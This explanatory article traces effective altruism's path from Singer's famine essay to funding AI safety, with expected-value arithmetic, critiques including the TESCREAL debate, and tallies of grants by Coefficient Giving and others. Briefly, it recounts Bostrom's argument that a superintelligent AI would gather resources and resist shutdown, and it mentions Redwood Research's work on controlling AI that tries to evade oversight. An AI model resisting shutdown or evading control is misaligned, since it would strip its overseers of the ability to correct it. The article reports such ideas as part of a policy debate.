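# Effective altruism's influence on AI safety, and the charge that it frames AI risk narrowly and to the industry's benefit

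## What is effective altruism, and how did it come to care about AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement without formal membership that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and time can do the most good. It took shape in the late 2000s among Oxford philosophers and a few people in American finance who wanted to know which charities saved the most lives per dollar. Within a decade, some of its largest donors were also paying for research on how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and their money built much of the early field of AI safety. Critics, most prominently the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, say that this money pulls teaching and research towards speculative disasters and so helps the companies that build AI. Since September 2026, the White House and some technology investors have attacked EA as an enemy of those companies.

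### From famine relief to charity rankings

Effective altruism's moral starting point is Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). In late 1971, at least nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care, and Singer, an Australian philosopher, asked what people in rich countries owed them. He argued that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. A person who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter little compared with a child's death. The principle applies regardless of distance, so the passer-by also ought to give money if relief workers can use it to help a child ten thousand miles away. It applies even when millions of other people could give and don't. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that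 most people are wrong to treat it as generosity.

Unlike the passer-by at the pond, a donor to a foreign charity usually can't see who needs help or be sure that the help will work. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had been researching charities in their spare time with six friends who, like them, worked in finance. In 2007 the two left their jobs to start GiveWell, which tries to find out how much good charities do and tell donors. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, private foundations had refused to share what they had found. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP that existing charity ratings looked at things like overheads and executive pay, in an article that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran in October 2026.

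In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Two years later that group and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, set up an umbrella body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name.

### The test for choosing a problem

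To choose between causes such as malaria, prison reform and asteroid strikes, rather than between charities within one cause, effective altruists use a test of scale, neglectedness and solvability (many say "importance" for scale and "tractability" for solvability). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a detailed version and credits the original to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety.

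Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much money or labour already goes into it. Multiplied together, they give the quantity a donor wants:

*good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

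As a hypothetical example of the formula, suppose that eliminating a disease would save a million lives, and that doubling the spending on it would get 1% of the way there, saving 10,000 lives. If the world now spends $10 million on the disease, doubling that costs $1,000 per life saved. If the world already spends $1 billion, the same progress costs $100,000 per life. Other things being equal, a problem therefore ranks higher when less is already being spent on it, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone was working on catastrophes from AI.

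The test is a weak measuring tool, and its users mostly admit it. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so a motivated analyst could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. It also says that solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires a prediction. Very few people try to solve the equation with exact numbers, according to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving says that it now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago and tractability somewhat less, and that it will work on a problem that is not neglected. Each of these changes favours a cause like AI risk, where the stakes are very high, the remedies are uncertain and many people already work in the field.

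### How the sum comes out for AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, poses such a risk because it might pursue goals its makers never intended, and its makers might be unable to stop it. Forecasts about AGI are hard to compare because the term has no agreed definition.

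The argument also often uses longtermism, the view that the welfare of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Singer argued that physical distance does not weaken the duty to help someone, and longtermism applies similar reasoning to distance in time. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) goes further and argues that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future.

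Suppose a donor has $1 million. At $5,000 per life, giving it to malaria charity would save 200 people. That rounded figure is about right, since GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $4,000 per life saved for preventive malaria medicine and $5,500 for nets. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a newer grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects it to avert 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each.

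Suppose that the same $1 million, spent on AI safety, lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of lives saved (the number at stake multiplied by the change in probability) is 8, far fewer than the money would save if spent on malaria. But extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If there would have been 100 trillion (10^14) of them, the same reduction in risk is worth 100,000 expected lives, 500 times as many as the malaria spending would save.

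So far, spending on AI safety saves more expected lives than malaria charity only when counting people who do not exist yet. Under a more optimistic guess about what the money achieves, it does so even without them. If $1 million cuts the risk by one in ten million, it saves 800 expected lives among people already living, four times as many as the same money would save through malaria charity.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 million | Expected lives saved, counting only living people | Expected lives saved among 100 trillion future people | Lives saved by malaria charity |
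|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 100,000 | 200 |
| One in 40 million | 200 | 2.5 million | 200 |
| One in ten million | 800 | 10 million | 200 |

The middle row, one in 40 million, is the point at which AI safety matches malaria charity for a donor who cares only about people alive today. At that rate, if every dollar reduced the risk equally, $400 billion would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On the pessimistic guess in the top row, the same cut would cost $10 trillion.

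The estimated cost of saving a life with malaria nets is based on evidence. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that GiveWell's analysts started with a systematic review of net studies and estimated that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. They then compared child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one province had recently handed out nets. They still consider the data on malaria deaths in the country imprecise. Errors of that sort might double the estimated cost of saving a life, but it is hard to see how they could multiply it by a hundred.

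Whether people not yet born should count is a question of value that no survey will settle. Treating a minute chance of saving everyone as equal to almost certainly saving a few is also a value judgment. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case may depend on a controversial assumption about very small probabilities.

The figure of 100 trillion lives is a forecast, and a cautious one by longtermist standards. It comes from the smallest scenario in Greaves and MacAskill's table, which assumes ten billion lives per century for ten thousand centuries, a span based on how long mammal species last. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gets the same total from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. The table goes up to 10^45 lives for a scenario with settlement of the galaxy and conscious software. Greaves and MacAskill note that the largest scenario to which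 one gives any credence tends to dominate the average, which is a good reason to distrust precise-looking totals.

The remaining figure, the cut in risk per $1 million, is a guess, and it determines the answer for anyone who counts only people alive today. The two guesses in the worked example differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody has an experiment that could show which is more accurate. Both values appear in a table by 80,000 Hours, but as estimates of the effect of one extra person working on a problem, not of $1 million. The organisation calls its figures extremely approximate and advises readers not to put weight on them.

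Estimates of the total risk are easier to find. Ord puts the existential risk from general AI over the next century at 10%, based on a 50% chance that it arrives and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite that number alongside a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median answer was 5%. They describe the AI estimates as the most speculative they use, more so than those for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Even a correct total would not show how much spending reduces the risk. Spending might barely reduce a large risk, and it could even increase the risk if research meant to make AI safer also made it more useful and so brought the danger sooner.

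Shulman and Thornley nevertheless argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter at all. They think the longtermist case proves too much, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. If they are right, critics of EA's influence who refute longtermism still have to answer the case based on living people, which depends on how large the risk is and how much money can reduce it. 80,000 Hours' *How to compare global problems for yourself* claims more broadly that people of all moral views have more reason to work on existential risk than they normally realise. That claim is too strong, because it does not hold for people who think extra spending would achieve nothing.

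### How the worry reached the donors

People who already feared AI were part of the movement from early on, so it did not start with malaria and reach AI through this calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study, among other things, threats to humanity's survival. Staff at the institute, which has since closed, helped 80,000 Hours develop the scoring test. Online, a community of "rationalists" formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that a superintelligent machine, one far cleverer than any person, might kill everyone. His followers gathered on the forum LessWrong to discuss how to reason well about evidence and probability, an interest they shared with the charity analysts. The Standard reports that the two movements still overlap heavily in membership and ideas.

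Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a much wider public. He argued that a machine far more capable than people would be very hard to correct once it was running, because almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a new nonprofit, brought AI researchers together with people from this circle at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to keep AI beneficial, and academics found it easier to raise the subject in public.

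Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, came next. It began inside GiveWell as a partnership with Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple intend to give away most of their fortune. Karnofsky, who had helped start GiveWell to find the best charities for the poor, also co-founded Open Philanthropy. Around 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a priority, and in June 2017 it became a separate organisation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making the argument for about a decade before Open Philanthropy took it up, which counts against the charge that money created the concern but doesn't settle whether money later shaped the ideas.

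### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, though in the debate over EA the term often refers only to work on catastrophic harm. Much of the field's technical work is on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. AI ethics is the research tradition that studies documented harms of AI, including those involving discrimination, surveillance, labour and accountability.

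AI safety and AI ethics researchers can explain the same failure differently. Suppose a hiring program marks down applications from women. A safety researcher would probably suspect that the engineers had given the program the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would be more likely to examine the employer's past decisions, which the program learned from, and ask who is accountable for the result. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says the two groups also understand "alignment" differently, with safety researchers treating it as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice.

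Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics, and sorted them by vocabulary. Only 9.5% used terms from both fields, and 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Individual authors were less clearly divided, since 51% of those with at least two papers in the set had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also say, as background, that effective altruism has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety. Their data record who wrote with whom, but not who funded the work or what the authors believed.

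### Who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism has no membership list, so any count of its members depends on the criterion used. The easiest criterion to check is whether someone has signed a pledge. Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income* reports 11,207 people with a lifetime pledge, but the group, which calls itself one of the first organisations to embody effective altruism, separates its own focus on giving from the movement's other projects. Its members are also a poor guide to who cares about AI. In 2025, 48% of pledged donations went to global health and wellbeing and 14% to reducing global catastrophic risks of all kinds. Receiving a grant is no better as a sign of membership. Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, but a charity that accepts a grant to hand out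 mosquito nets is not taking a position on superintelligence.

It is hard to tell whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, belongs to the movement. He says he does not. The Standard notes that Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him. A family tie is weak evidence of what someone believes, but a denial is not strong evidence either, because the label has become a political liability and people still associate it with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA champion who went to prison for fraud.

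Some people share the movement's conclusions about AI without having heard its arguments about charity, and others accept the arguments but dislike the people in the movement. The safest way to test the critics' claims is to name the funder, grant or doctrine in question. Anyone can check a claim about Coefficient Giving's spending against its grants. A claim that "effective altruists" control a company or a field is much harder to test, because the person making it decides who counts as one.

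## What exactly do the critics claim?

Timnit Gebru, already a prominent critic of the AI industry, set out her case against effective altruism's role in AI in an essay for Wired in 2022, the year Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. She had co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Time, she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

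### The argument of the Wired essay

Gebru, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, argues that the movement's influence on AI research has created a race to develop harmful systems. Her argument has four steps:

1. Wealthy EA donors believe that AGI is likely inevitable.
2. Acting on that belief, they fund companies, research institutes, courses and prizes.
3. Research follows the funding.
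4. The result is a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

Donors' beliefs and grants are largely public. Whether the funding shapes research is harder to establish, because donors and researchers may have already shared the same views before the researchers received any money. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that worry about AI and money meant to make it safer have led companies to build it faster.

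There is some evidence for that assumption. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with a critical part in the decision to start the company, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Altman may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky wants companies like OpenAI to stop. Anthropic is a clearer case. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and they started a rival that now builds some of the most capable models in the world. So fear of AGI can lead people to build it. That doesn't show how much slower the race would have been without such people, because other technology companies had money and commercial reasons of their own.

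### Four claims that need different evidence

Gebru and other critics make four claims that people often conflate. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

One claim is that researchers study what EA donors care about, and would have studied something else without their money. A list of grants can't establish this, because a donor who wants more work on alignment will give to people who already want to do it. Better evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, or from looking at what researchers did when a donor's funding suddenly stopped, as Bankman-Fried's did in 2022.

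Critics also claim that the focus on catastrophe serves the companies that build the most capable AI models. This could be true even if every donor and researcher were sincere. Talk of machines that might end the world can make a product sound powerful, and it can lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Treating AGI as inevitable may also help these companies by making it seem pointless to ask whether anyone should build it. A chief executive's warning that AI is dangerous is weak evidence either way. Stronger evidence would come from which laws safety advocates ask for, which companies lobby for or against them, and who gains when they pass.

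Critics claim that concern about AI catastrophe crowds out concern about harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance. This assumes that money or attention is limited, so that devoting more to extinction risk leaves less for present harms. If concern about both has grown, the claim looks weaker, although concern about present harms might have grown even more without the focus on catastrophe.

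Finally, some critics object to the ideology itself, saying that effective altruism and related movements grew out of a discredited tradition and still carry its prejudices. Historians can check the movements' origins against documents, but showing that the prejudices survive would take something like a survey comparing people in these movements with similar people outside them.

These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one may not support another. If a single foundation paid for most of a country's malaria research, it would steer the field, but malaria would still kill children. Similarly, proof that EA donors decide what AI safety researchers study would not show that the researchers are wrong about the danger. Proof that the field's founders held repugnant views would not show whether their successors' grants had drawn any researchers away from studying bias.

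### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Torres make the charge of a tainted ideology most fully in *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, a paper published in the journal First Monday in 2024. Émile P. Torres is a philosopher who used to write alongside leading transhumanists and now identifies as an "ardent apostate". TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies that Gebru and Torres say drive the race to build AGI.

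The acronym began as a convenience, because spelling out the ties between these groups for every person in the paper was unmanageable. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live conversation between Torres and Gebru, Torres gave the example of Bostrom, who has ties to several of the groups. He helped to found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru said that she was mainly interested in the connection between AGI and eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

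| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, the mind and the lifespan |
| Extropianism | Humanity should spread into space and create or become new kinds of minds; its community was most active in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will surpass human intelligence, an event known as the singularity, and people should help to bring it about |
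| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with technology and so achieve much of what religions promise |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | People should do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | The far future should weigh heavily in decisions now |

The items on this list differ in kind. Transhumanism and longtermism are doctrines, which a person can believe or reject. Rationalism and effective altruism are at least as much communities as doctrines, and their members argue with one another about nearly everything.

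Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics through transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their history of eugenics as two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they thought desirable to have more children, and tried to stop those they called unfit from having any. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. People such as Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and outspoken eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, link the two waves. Gebru and Torres then tie the other six ideologies to transhumanism through shared ideas and members.

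They also find that these communities share prejudices and a story about the future in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. As evidence of prejudice, they quote offensive statements by prominent figures, point to support for Charles Murray, an American writer on race and intelligence, and note how much these communities talk about IQ, a preoccupation they trace back to the first eugenicists. By their account, a handful of current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. These billionaires include both Moskovitz, who pays for AI safety research, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. Because the total combines their money, it can't be used to judge what EA money does.

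The paper's practical argument is about testing. Engineers know what a program that looks for fractures in X-rays is for, so they can run it on X-rays with known answers, count its mistakes and decide whether it is good enough for a hospital. Nobody can design a test like that for a system that is supposed to do any task. Gebru and Torres conclude that such systems are inherently unsafe, and they urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They add that general systems use enormous resources, and that the harm falls mostly on people who are already marginalised. In their view, companies that present the pursuit of AGI as a safety project also escape responsibility for the products they sell.

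This is the paper's best argument, and it doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics. It isn't conclusive, because a developer can test a general system for particular dangers, such as giving someone useful help with a weapon, and a regulator can restrict where people use it. But those tests leave gaps that many safety researchers also worry about. Yudkowsky himself concludes that nobody should build AGI with current knowledge, so he is closer to Gebru and Torres on what companies should do next than the tone of the dispute suggests.

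### Does the ancestry matter?

The obvious reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming it does the genetic fallacy. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post that makes this reply, compares the acronym TESCREAL to an imaginary ideology, "Demotism", which would cover every system that claims to rest on the rule of the people, including democracy, fascism and communism. Someone could then argue against democracy by listing the crimes of fascism and communism. This method would discredit anything, since anything can be grouped with something worse.

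The blogger also disputes the claim that effective altruism descends from eugenics through transhumanism. The blogger argues that the movement comes from MacAskill, Ord and Singer, that none of them is a eugenicist, and that mixing with transhumanists later does not change its origins. The history in the previous section mostly supports this, since Singer's argument about famine and GiveWell's charity research did not depend on any theory of human enhancement. But the blogger deals with Singer too quickly. Disability-rights campaigners have protested for decades against his view that parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn, and many of them would see a link with eugenics in that view, independent of transhumanism.

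Gebru and Torres can answer the charge of genetic fallacy because their case does not rest on ancestry alone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the institute's page about the paper, says that racism, ableism, sexism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its systems harm marginalised groups as a result. If that is right, the history explains where a current fault came from, and citing it is not fallacious.

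The claim about the present therefore needs its own evidence, and that evidence is weak. Offensive remarks by well-known people don't show that prejudice is more common among people who work on AGI than among other engineers or philosophers, because collecting the worst quotations from any large movement will produce some. The inference from prejudiced people to harmful systems is weaker still, because Gebru had already offered a simpler explanation. In the paper that led to her losing her job at Google, she and her coauthors argued that language models are biased because companies chose speed over safety, which would produce biased models whatever the engineers thought about human enhancement.

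### Do the seven belong together?

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan objects that the bundle joins people who disagree about the most important things. Brennan is replying as an insider, a member of the rationalist community writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. The main example is Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he fears superintelligence, while Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths it could have prevented.

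In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had named Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and partly blamed the accelerationists, who want AI built quickly and without regulation. Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult".

Such quarrels do not change Torres's view. "Family disputes can be vicious," Torres told Religion News Service, but the groups agree on almost everything else. Torres even includes effective accelerationism in the bundle, though it has no letter in the acronym and began partly to mock effective altruists. In Torres's view, the two camps differ about timing. Many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence and the accelerationists think it is, but both want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

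Brennan concedes part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can have their argument only because they agree that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to decide how it goes, and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. The acronym is useful to an outsider puzzled by what people in Silicon Valley take for granted.

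The TESCREAL theory is much less useful for predicting what anyone will do. Two people who belong to the TESCREAL bundle may disagree about whether AGI should be banned or built by next year, just as two people who believe in liberal democracy may vote differently. Because the theory fits both positions on AGI equally well, it has trouble explaining why companies race to build it.

Brennan also points out that a person can worry about AI without accepting the rest. Torres has replied to this kind of objection that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare, and care about neither AGI nor longtermism, do not count as TESCREALists. That is a fair concession, but it doesn't cover people who care a good deal about AGI without sharing the vision that is supposed to unite the bundle. Shulman and Thornley argue for spending money on AI safety because of the benefits to people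 already alive, a reason that someone with no interest in space colonies or digital minds can accept.

Many researchers hold none of the seven views, and Brennan remarks that a large number of people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Jaiswal notes that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone trying to build AGI subscribes to them, but still maintain that the ideologies drive the race. That is possible, since an engineer can work towards a goal that a founder or an investor chose for other reasons. But the argument then depends mainly on a few powerful people, and the critics need to show that those people would have acted differently without the ideology, because profit, national rivalry and scientific ambition would each be enough to make someone want a machine that can do any job.

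Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes the related complaint that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. The researchers who named the field in the 1950s, half a century before effective altruism, already hoped to build machines with the general abilities of a human mind. Lazar also says that few scholars have engaged seriously with the idea because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack those who disagree with them. Torres answered that whether an argument is polemical is subjective, that some anger is reasonable given what the movement believes, and that the term is new and gaining use, but these points do not address the objection about the missing history.

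### What the ideas might justify

Torres also calls the bundle dangerous for a reason that does not depend on its origins. If the goal is paradise for trillions of future people, Torres argues, it is hard to rule out any means of reaching it, including neglecting or harming people alive now. Torres cites philosophers in the movement who have argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many living people.

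Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments and that hardly anyone acts on them. People who have reorganised their lives around AI generally expect it within decades and think the danger is substantial, so they are not acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. Large EA funders also fund work to help both present and future people. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who believed AI might cause human extinction in thirty years would worry about it, whether or not they accepted longtermism.

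That seems right about most of what these people do, which is fundraising, research and talking to governments, but it is less reassuring about the exceptions. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions outside the classroom, and that the danger comes from this. Bankman-Fried's fraud is the best-known example. Other effective altruists condemned it afterwards, but that does not show that the ideas played no part.

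Torres goes further and says that humanity is pushed aside and eliminated even in the best outcome of the race to AGI. Brennan finds this absurd as a description of Yudkowsky, whom they call one of the most anti-death people they have ever met. The two are partly arguing about what survival means. They need to know whether a copy of someone's memories and personality running on a computer is still that person to say whether a future of such minds would be human survival or extinction. More evidence about AI companies won't settle that question.

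### Criticism that does without eugenics

Some critics reach a similar verdict with a simpler argument. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviewing MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books in 2015, argued that effective altruism leaves existing power structures alone. It advises well-off people on how to do the most good in the world as it stands, but says much less about why some people have fortunes to give away and others need their help. After the cryptocurrency collapse, The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* was blunter, describing a movement that avoids anything likely to offend billionaires.

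In the case of AI, critics worry that a donor who made a fortune in technology will fund research on how to control powerful systems but never ask whether a few companies should own them. The movement's test for choosing a problem leaves room for that question, since a donor applying it should favour breaking up a company if that would do more good per dollar than alignment research. In practice, people using the test probably favour alignment research, because political change is very hard to predict and an analyst who dislikes guessing will rate it lower.

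Srinivasan's argument is easier to test than the one about eugenics, because it implies that EA money will rarely go to causes that hurt rich donors or the companies they invest in. Support from EA-funded groups for laws that AI developers oppose would be evidence against it. The White House's complaint that the movement is an enemy of those developers also suggests that it has caused them some trouble.

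A 2025 paper by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, made a broader criticism of narratives about long-term risks from AI. A chief executive or a government minister can tell such a story without having taken money from an EA donor or read Singer. Even a complete account of who paid whom would therefore not answer this criticism. An answer has to address who tells the story and what they gain from it.

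## Who pays for AI safety, and how are the donors tied to AI companies?

Donors close to effective altruism pay for nearly all of the philanthropic work on AI safety, and for roughly half of all AI safety work if the AI companies' own safety teams are included. Both figures are estimates, because funders define AI safety differently and the companies publish little about what they spend. Several of the biggest donors also bought early shares in Anthropic that are now worth billions of dollars. In 2026 critics began to argue that the people who are supposed to judge Anthropic make money when its value rises.

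### Counting the grants

A public dataset released in July 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, each with a date, a source and a confidence rating. Its compiler searched funders' announcements, tax filings and government pages. The events include 79 grants with a stated amount, funder and year, which total about $764 million.

Five government sources account for $309 million, or 40% of that total. The UK's AI Security Institute makes up $159 million of this, and ARIA, a British agency that backs high-risk research, $74 million. The rest is from Canada ($36.5 million), the US National Science Foundation ($20 million) and Australia ($19.7 million). Three smaller government funders bring the government total to $339 million.

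| Source of the money | Itemised grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $177 million | 23% |
| Smaller EA funds, including the FTX Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy | $41 million | 5% |
| Jaan Tallinn, directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $149 million | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute | $39 million | 5% |
| Governments | $339 million | 44% |
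| Schmidt Sciences and a fund run by AI companies | $19 million | 3% |

EA donors, counted strictly as those in the first two rows, gave 28% of the money. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and became concerned about the danger of AI after reading Yudkowsky. He supports many of the same organisations as the EA funds, and counting him raises the share to 48%. Adding the Future of Life Institute would raise it to 53%, though its best-known donors, Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin, are more loosely allied with the movement.

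The table overstates what governments have spent so far, because several of their entries are budgets for years to come. Canada's covers five years and Australia's covers four. The dataset also leaves out $268 million that investors put into companies selling safety tools, because investors expect a return. Its biggest gap is that the compiler captured only part of what Coefficient Giving gave.

### Coefficient Giving's own totals

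Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical research, security and field-building (courses, fellowships and other spending meant to enlarge the field), according to its head of AI grantmaking in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The total of $519 million is more than all the government money in the table.

That overturns one of the dataset's main findings, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset has a second series of yearly totals for Open Philanthropy, which add up to about $277 million by the end of 2023. Adding the funder's own figures for the next two years gives roughly $795 million, instead of the table's $177 million. This raises Coefficient Giving's share of the total from 23% to about 58% and lowers the governments' share from 44% to about 25%. The categories don't match perfectly, but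 the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, about $1 billion of this year's AI money should come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

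Other figures for the same funder differ, mostly because they cover different things. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a separate total for technical research. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants, adds up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds.

| Amount | Year | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46 million | 2024 | Technical research | Coefficient Giving |
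| $168 million | 2024 | Technical research, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| $157 million | 2025 | Technical research | Coefficient Giving |
| $351 million | 2025 | Technical research, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| $400 million | 2025 | Public grants from two funds | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Over $1 billion | 2025 | All causes, including global health | Coefficient Giving |
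| Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | Technical research, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |

The often-repeated figure of $336 million for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research since 2017 is out of date. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on the independence of AI safety groups, gives this figure and puts it at 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. By the funder's own broad definition, spending in 2024 and 2025 alone came to $519 million, so the figure can't include both years. The same article later mistakenly describes the $336 million as spending on all causes since 2011. Spending on all causes since 2014 exceeds $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

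Press coverage since 2023 has also credited EA donors with spending nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent" for AI safety. Taken literally, that figure is too high, because the dataset's itemised grants from every source and for every purpose total only about $430 million by the end of 2023. It is plausible only if "talent" includes research grants, think tanks and prizes as well as scholarships and student groups, which together make up nearly the whole field.

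### One very large donor

The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $554 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of it. Nearly all the rest came from Tallinn's fund and others close to the movement. The main exception was $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Some of the figures overlap because these funders also give to one another, but not by enough to change the overall pattern.

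In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. It adds that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Policy groups have an extra reason to want this, because a conservative think tank is more persuasive to Republicans if conservatives fund it.

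Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems even if they try to evade it, shows how an organization's funding can fluctuate when it depends on a few donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found in Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Accounting may explain part of the drop, since American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. In 2026, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

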